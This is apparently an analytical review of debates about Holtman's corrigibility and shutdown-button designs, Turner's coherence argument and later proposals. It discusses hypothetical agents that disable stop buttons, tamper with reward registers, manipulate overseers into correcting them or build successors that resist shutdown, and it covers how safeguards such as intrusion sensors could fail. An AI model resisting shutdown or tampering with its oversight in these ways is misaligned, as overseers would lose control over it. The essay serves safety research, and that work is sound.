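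This answers part of the objection, because knowledge of the stop device gives the agent no motive to remove it if the planning calculation never uses that knowledge. The rest of the reply shows only that a designer *could* leave self-knowledge out. It does not show that an agent without self-knowledge would be as capable, or that competing developers would accept any loss of capability. It also does not address the copy, which is a form of the unsolved sub-agent problem.

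The agent may also learn about its own core as it would about any other physical object in its surroundings, for instance by reading its design documents on the internet. Holtman accepts that his definition of a good learned model does not prevent this, and he describes how it could be dangerous. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the total to the core's input registers, where the reward function reads it. An agent that knows about the registers may find it easier to alter them than to make paperclips. Because it plans as if its actions did not depend on the circuits between input and output, it is mostly indifferent to what happens to them. It might wreck those circuits, and the software that obeys the stop button, while altering the registers.

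Holtman would cap the reward at, say, 5,000 paperclips a step and place intrusion sensors around the core. If the penalty for a detected intrusion is 200 times the most the agent could ever earn, even an attempt at tampering that has a 99% chance of going unnoticed carries an expected penalty of twice the largest possible gain, so it is not worth making. These measures work only if the agent predicts the sensors fairly accurately, so its world model must be right about the core's surroundings even though it is wrong about what the core does.

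A second reader doubted that anyone could build such a planner, because nobody can pick out the compute core inside a black-box learned model. Holtman agreed that this would be hard, but said his method doesn't require it. The learned function, which can be an opaque neural network, predicts only how the surroundings respond to a given action. The designers write the part that supplies the action, and they put the false description there. This answers the objection as the reader put it, provided that the learned function uses the action it receives.

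The same reader worried that an agent might begin a plan by releasing a dozen hazards it meant to keep under control, leaving nobody to control them once it stopped. Holtman replied that his design does not try to repair harm already under way when people press the button too late. That is a concession, although he was right that Yudkowsky's remarks had been about other problems.

### Predicting the action instead of using it

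Holtman had already seen that the learned function might ignore the action. Write S(s′, s, a) for the true probability that the surroundings pass from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. The learned function L is meant to approximate S. But another function could fit the record equally well:

L⁻(s′, s, a) = S(s′, s, π(s))

Here π(s) is the action the real core would choose in state s. L⁻ makes its predictions from a model of the core and ignores the action a. Every observation in the record came from an action the core chose, so L⁻ can match them all perfectly. But it is useless for planning, because it predicts the same result for every action the agent considers.

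The reader asked why L⁻ would not count as a good model if it predicted the given actions correctly. Holtman answered that a good model must match S for every combination of state and action, including those the agent has never tried. He proposed a test in which engineers set up a state, send the actuators an action that the core would definitely not choose there, and observe what happens. L⁻ will probably predict the result incorrectly.

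Random exploration puts such cases into the training data. Learning systems also usually learn the more compact of two explanations, which tends to eliminate L⁻ as well. Holtman regards this as the standard engineering solution to what MIRI calls the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can predict its own choice reasons badly about the option it will not take.

His reply settles the question of definition, but whether a real learning system will find the right function is an empirical question. The stop button is a difficult case because a stopped agent performs only the null action, so its record contains almost no evidence of what other actions would do after a press. A model could fit that record perfectly by predicting that none of the agent's actions has any effect after a press. In a planning world built from this model, pressing the button would still disable the agent, which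 would again have a reason to protect itself from the button.

Holtman's test would catch the error if engineers moved the actuators while the button was pressed. The paper also allows the record to start with data from a simulator, which could include such cases. Either precaution seems feasible for a factory robot. It is much harder to sample the situations that matter most to Yudkowsky, where an untested action could be catastrophic.

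### Turner's incoherence argument

Alex Turner, another reader of the transcripts, could find no formal analysis of Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility conflicts with coherence, so he wrote one. In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, posted under the name TurnTrout, he used the coherence standard of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM), who proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

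In Turner's example, an agent starts at B, one of three places, A, B and C. It acts for ten steps and is scored only on its final state. It can first disable correction and then move freely. If it doesn't, people replace its policy with one that takes it to a place they choose. Turner calls the agent strictly corrigible if disabling correction is never among its best options, and he wants this to hold whichever place people choose.

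If the score depends only on where the agent ends up, accepting correction is never strictly better than disabling it. Suppose people choose C. The agent could disable correction and walk to C by itself for the same score.

Designers could instead score every corrected state above every uncorrected one. The agent would then accept correction, but it would also have a reason to manipulate people into correcting it if they weren't already going to. A fixed ranking of final states therefore cannot produce an agent that accepts correction without also seeking it. Turner concluded that an agent that accepts correction but does not manipulate people into it would have to be VNM-incoherent.

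One commenter applied Holtman's 2019 remedy to this example, adding a balancing term at the moment of correction and giving low scores to the states where correction is disabled. The agent then had no incentive to disable correction or to manipulate anyone. Turner objected that manipulation would still be one of several equally good options, which his strict definition rules out. The commenter agreed with the broader conclusion and gave the example of an agent that manipulates a person and then erases the memory of it. The world may end up exactly as if the person had changed their mind unaided, so an agent that looks only at results will be indifferent between the two histories, though a corrigible agent should not be.

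Holtman replied that the proof holds only if the reward function depends on the final state alone. Most reward functions score every step, so they can penalise an agent for disabling correction when it does so. Turner had considered this and called it a "hacky prohibition". Holtman took the proof to show that designers may need such prohibitions, since corrigibility is a preference about an agent's methods, not the final state it reaches.

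He is right about the scope of the proof, but his reply makes the VNM standard nearly useless for settling the dispute. Once a reward function can score actions as well as results, almost any behaviour maximises some reward function. Holtman's own planner, for example, maximises one that gives a reward of 1 for following its policy. In the thread, he made a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss and are a common test of coherence. An agent trained to lose at poker is easy to exploit for money, yet it does exactly what it is rewarded for.

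Holtman suspected that Yudkowsky was using "coherence" to mean a stronger property, one that almost always brings an incentive for self-preservation. No theorem in the exchange establishes that stronger claim, which depends on Yudkowsky's expectations about what training produces.

Turner later criticized his own analysis for a related reason. In a May 2023 note, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because rewards in real training adjust a network's parameters rather than serve as its goals. That criticism also limits what Holtman's diagrams can establish. They describe an agent that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest reward, but a network trained by reward need not contain such a search for designers to edit.

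## What would count as a solution, and where the exchange stopped

Turner and Yudkowsky had clashed with Holtman earlier in 2021, under a forum post in which Holtman described the many meanings people had given to "corrigibility". Yudkowsky commented to question whether the AI safety educator Robert Miles had coined the word, and another reader found the 2014 comment in which Miles suggested it. Yudkowsky also noticed a link to Holtman's 2019 paper. He had not read it, but said he would be very surprised if it did what its abstract promised, and warned readers not to take such "very large claims" at face value. Holtman was puzzled, because he didn't think the claims were large.

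### A proof about six properties

Turner, who had read about six pages, took Holtman's promise of a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents literally. He asked whether he could hand over AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent with unlimited computing power, and get back an agent that did useful work and never got in people's way. He wrote that this would be "an absolute breakthrough", but that he did not know how to begin defining such a property. He suspected that Holtman had proved something about a formal property and then described it in words that suggested their ordinary meaning. In his own work on power-seeking, Turner writes POWER in capitals for the formal quantity and argues separately that it is a good stand-in for power in the ordinary sense.

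Holtman replied that mathematicians routinely use a word in both ways. His paper lists six properties, five of them from the 2015 paper, and uses "corrigible" as shorthand for an agent that provably has them. In 2019 he had assumed that readers in the field would connect the word with the 2015 list, but later that year he found that their ideas of corrigibility were "all over the place".

Turner's own idea was closer to one of Yudkowsky's, that a corrigible agent should have something like humility. It would understand that its motives might be flawed in ways it could not repair, and would therefore defer to people. Turner thought indifference to the button was necessary for corrigibility but not sufficient. Holtman did not know how to formalise humility either, which is partly why he worked on indifference.

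Holtman conceded that prediction mistakes can weaken the safety layer in AIXI. AIXI has to learn about its world, so it can make mistakes that the agent in his proofs by definition cannot make.

Turner then offered a milder reading of the abstract, in which the layer "significantly increases the probability" that advanced agents will not resist correction, and Holtman said that was what he had meant. This claim is easier to believe, but it differs from what he proved, which is that an agent has the six properties if certain assumptions hold. How likely a real machine is to satisfy those assumptions is an engineering judgement, which nobody can yet check on advanced agents.

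### The button and the rock

Turner also raised the problem of symbol grounding, which is how to make an element of the agent's model refer reliably to the intended thing in the real world. Suppose AIXI observes the off switch as a channel that carries a 0 or a 1. How would it distinguish worlds where people press the switch from worlds where a rock falls on it?

Any press of the button stops Holtman's agent, so the agent doesn't have to work out whether a person or a rock pressed it. Holtman did not trust a learned system to make that distinction in every future emergency, so he accepted that a stray rock might sometimes stop the agent for no good reason. He added that existing AI agents detect simple binary signals all the time.

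This is a good answer for a stop button, since an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than a missed one. But Holtman's definition of corrigibility refers to *authorised* people, and a button works for anyone who presses it, so locks and guards have to keep unauthorised people away. They matter even more for his input terminal, where an intruder could give the agent a new goal instead of stopping it. Holtman had noted in his post that an agent would be safer if it put up some resistance to accidental presses, although this would make it less corrigible by the most obvious measure.

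### How much risk is acceptable

Holtman thought his critics were judging him by a "utopian" standard. In his view, MIRI and many forum users hoped that mathematics would one day produce agents with no remaining risk under any circumstances, so any proof that relied on assumptions was bound to disappoint them. He said that neither he nor anyone else could offer that. His techniques leave a low but non-zero risk of failure when engineers apply them to a well-tested system.

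If the agent's world model is a black box, Holtman would test it under the conditions in which it will work and then keep those conditions from changing. For a paperclip factory, this means keeping the agent inside and "crazy people and/or radically new technologies" out. Engineers could combine physical barriers, overseers with a kill switch, automatic interlocks and a design that gives the agent little reason to leave.

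Turner answered that people might not survive testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asked whether keeping its environment unchanged meant "pausing the world forever". Holtman called the first point almost a tautology, but he dismissed it too quickly. Engineers can learn from a failed test of a bridge component because the failure happens in a laboratory. If an AI can get out of the laboratory, the test that would reveal the fault may itself be a disaster. Holtman's barriers help only against an agent that cannot defeat them, and the reason to build a very capable agent is often to have it work in the wider world.

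Holtman openly acknowledged the limits of his methods. In reply to Turner, he took up the case of AIs that rebuild their entire reasoning systems, although Turner's objection was not confined to them. Holtman said that until there are huge breakthroughs, anyone who cares about safety should not build such an AI. This is sensible advice, but it makes his solution depend on everyone else following it too.

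### The contest thread

By late 2022, Holtman was saying openly that the main obstacle was political. On 22 November, a project called AI Alignment Awards announced two research contests with prizes of up to $100,000, one of them on the shutdown problem as the 2015 paper had posed it. The senior judges included Soares, Ngo and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Holtman liked the attention to a neglected subject but found it strange to begin with 500-word essays. He also thought the panel was unbalanced, because he associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs an entire scientific revolution. He volunteered to join it. He considered the technical problem of corrigibility "mostly solved by now, even for AGI". The open problem, he wrote, was how to force people to use the methods when they were careless or stood to lose money by using them.

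Another user asked for the papers, and Holtman gave an annotated list. He included the 2015 paper as a famous failure that had "somehow launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard". He grouped Armstrong's work and his own under indifference. He also listed agents that stop and ask a supervisor when unsure, short-sighted agents, and systems that only make predictions. These approaches satisfy different definitions of corrigibility, so the length of the list is little evidence that anyone has solved the version that worries Yudkowsky.

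Holtman did not think every method on the list was adequate. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent is unsure what a person wants and learns it from the person's behaviour. He noted that such an agent becomes less corrigible as it learns more, and suggested limiting what it learns.

He was much more optimistic about model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a world model and plans with it. Most of these algorithms, he claimed, approximate his input-terminal planner and therefore produce corrigible agents. If the remaining danger is that an incompetent agent will damage its own stop button by accident, then any proof that the algorithm converges on the best policy also shows that the agent becomes more corrigible as it learns. But the sceptics worry about competent resistance. Better learning helps against that only if the planner has the structure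 of Holtman's design, and he had not yet written the paper that would argue that it does.

He attached a similar condition to his estimate that making current systems corrigible requires little sacrifice. Developers would have to avoid several reinforcement learning methods, which he thought they should avoid anyway if they wanted systems they could verify.

One reader, who had read less than half of the 2019 paper, said it would be a big deal if Holtman had solved the version of the problem that MIRI had failed to solve. But this reader thought the hard part of alignment was how a training procedure relates to the model it produces. Calling corrigibility "mostly solved" might therefore be accurate for formal toy problems but mislead anyone who wanted to know how to make a real AGI corrigible.

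The same reader asked what was wrong with MIRI's impossibility results. Holtman answered that MIRI had no such results. It had proved that one approach failed, he said, and had expressed strong beliefs about the rest. He added that if the definition of corrigibility demands 100% safety, it is trivial to prove corrigibility impossible, because fallible people have to build and check the AI. He conceded that people can only speculate about real AGI before it exists. His optimism rested partly on a belief that governments would ban certain dangerous designs.

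Holtman also changed his explanation of why the 2015 design had failed. He no longer put much blame on the utility function being outside the modelled world, and now thought that Soares and colleagues had used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual. In their coin-toss problem, once the agent has built the arm that presses the button on tails, the conditional calculation gives 10 because it includes only the cases in which the coin lands heads. The counterfactual calculation leaves the coin as it is and gives what the agent would get if the press were somehow removed, which is 5. This is the same as without the arm, so the agent gains nothing by building it.

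### Consequences in which world?

Another participant, Simon, doubted that any of this dealt with the central difficulty. He argued that an AI must search for ways to reach a goal to achieve something people cannot yet do. He imagined a huge language model trained on all human knowledge and asked to solve quantum gravity. Unless its training had already put the answer within reach, it would fail at the first attempt. It might succeed if it could prompt itself repeatedly and learn from its own feedback, but then it would be doing consequentialist reasoning. Simon concluded that a theoretical solution had to work for an AI that reasons this way, but not that such an AI could never be shut down.

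Holtman agreed with most of this. He said many uses of AI need some form of optimisation, and he thought he might agree with Yudkowsky that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", depending on the definitions. But counterfactual planning raises a further question: "judge one's conduct by its consequences in what world exactly?" His agent can search as hard as any other, but it rates its plans by their results in a world where the stop button does nothing.

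This answers Simon's argument as stated, because the power of a search does not determine the world in which it judges plans. It helps less with an AI that learns to search during training, because the developers have not written the world in which the AI judges its plans and may not know how to find that world. Simon said he would probably read Holtman's 2021 paper and respond, hopefully within a week.

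### After MIRI

Holtman had stopped trying to interest MIRI, and later arguments about his designs were mostly between other people.

When forum users began calling the 2019 paper "Holtman's neglected result", one of them spent an hour or two on it and concluded that it did not solve corrigibility. The user thought that g_c, the penalty that makes the agent look after equipment it will need after a button press, upset the balance and gave the agent a reason to press its own button. Holtman replied that, if so, the simulations would have shown it and his proof would have been impossible. He was right, since he calculates the balancing term from a reward function that already includes g_c. He was by then "knee-deep" in work on European AI policy and had no time for the wider discussion. He wrote that whether corrigibility is solved depends on what people mean by "corrigibility" and "solved",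 and that he might agree that some kinds remain unsolved.

The most searching criticism came from John Wentworth, one of the contest judges. When he proposed his own design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), a commenter asked whether he knew that Holtman had already solved MIRI's version of the problem. Wentworth looked at Holtman's paper for about an hour and decided that it "basically doesn't work". He expected the agent to build successors that resist shutdown. He also thought that patching each new fault, as Holtman did, would leave designs that fail under conditions nobody had considered.

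The commenter pointed to the simulation in which the agent with g_c builds a stoppable assembly line, and invited Wentworth to describe a world in which the design would fail. Wentworth suggested one in which the agent makes a single choice between creating a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever and creating a machine that makes petrol cars until someone presses the button, then switches to electric cars. He was confident that an agent without g_c would choose the first machine, but less sure what an agent with g_c would choose.

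Holtman's formula appears to support him about the agent without g_c. Suppose four steps remain after the button is pressed, with no discounting. The balancing term makes the agent value those steps by the old rewards, which are 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. The machine that ignores the button is worth 8 points and the obedient machine 4. Holtman had found such an agent indifferent, but his second assembly line took its stop signal from the agent. An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button never expects to send that signal. Wentworth's machine responds to the button directly, so its obedience lowers the agent's score.

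Using g_c should reverse the result. A machine that keeps making petrol cars would score below zero under the rewards that apply after the press, so the penalty would steer the agent toward the obedient machine. As in Holtman's engine factory example, this protection disappears if the machine makes something those rewards do not count.

Holtman had moved on to the problem he considered open, joining the committee that writes technical standards in support of the EU AI Act. He explained that if the experts there cannot agree on how to verify that a kind of system is safe enough, the standard will include no way for that system to comply. Developers may have other legal routes to the market, though he said that none of them avoids expert scrutiny entirely.

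### Later proposals

Researchers still disagree about what indifference can achieve. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) defined a form of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and proved that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, continued human autonomy and the avoidance of harm to the user. They cited Holtman's 2020 paper among the indifference methods and judged that such methods do not fully secure corrigibility, because an indifferent agent need not preserve equipment that it uses only for shutting down, or make sure that it receives the correct instruction. Holtman's g_c partly addresses the first problem. The second resembles Turner's worry about the rock, which Holtman chose to leave to the people guarding the button.

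Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. The cube-making agent would prefer some 50-hour runs to others, and some 100-hour runs to others, but would have no preference between a 50-hour run and a 100-hour run. If it spends five hours cutting the wire to its off switch, it makes 45 cubes instead of 50 in a 50-hour run, and 95 instead of 100 in a 100-hour run. Cutting the wire only helps by making the longer run more likely, and the agent ignores that benefit, so it leaves the wire alone.

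These preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern standard of coherence that Turner used. If "no preference" meant "equally good", 95 cubes and 100 cubes in a long run would each be as good as 50 in a short one, and so as good as each other, but the agent prefers 100 to 95. Thornley's proposal thus supports Holtman's view that an agent can give up some coherence and remain useful. But it still relies on training to produce these preferences, which is the step Yudkowsky doubts.

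Aran Nayebi keeps the agent's safety goals separate from its task reward and gives them priority. He proved that the higher-ranked goals still take priority when the agent has learned them with some error. He also proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will remain safe after someone has tampered with it, although auditors can settle the question for a fixed number of steps. This limit fits Holtman's position that perfect guarantees are unattainable, but it shows how much safety depends on keeping the original design intact.

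Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, focuses on training, when an AI that has only partly learned its intended goal may already have reason to resist further training. Hudson therefore wants goals that give the AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown, and wrote that the existing literature did not contain the specifications needed. Holtman's view of the literature in 2022 was much more favourable.

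Max Harms of MIRI would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he described a corrigible agent as one that obeys the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways and tells them when something may be going wrong. Earlier researchers usually wanted an agent that was corrigible while pursuing another goal, such as curing cancer. A supporter of Harms's idea argued that an agent without any other final goal has nothing to protect from correction, so the conflict MIRI describes never arises. Another reader still thought the problem needed major theoretical breakthroughs.

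Harms's agent would care about human control, whereas Holtman's has no direct incentive to interfere with it. Harms's agent could therefore be more helpful when something unexpected threatens the button. But its developers would have to give it a concept of human control, which is much harder to ground than a signal that is either 0 or 1.

Researchers can also test more now than in 2021, when Holtman remarked that almost no existing AI system resists its off switch. Few systems could have done so then, though Holtman had himself written that it is "trivially easy" to set up a toy world in which a simple agent learns to disable its button. By 2025, AI agents could click, type and search on a computer as a person does. Even so, people disagree about how to interpret evidence from such systems. One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* complained that pessimists treat every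 AI that is hard to steer as confirmation of their theory, and do not revise the theory when the problem turns out to have another cause and an easy fix.

In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms (2026) offered at least $200,000 in grants and prizes that year for work on corrigibility, including experiments on current models. He called the number of people working directly on it "vanishingly tiny". The fund welcomes formal theory and does not require applicants to share his approach, but it is unlikely to support work that is incompatible with mainstream machine learning. An applicant with a design like Holtman's would therefore have to explain how developers could build it into the kinds of AI they train.
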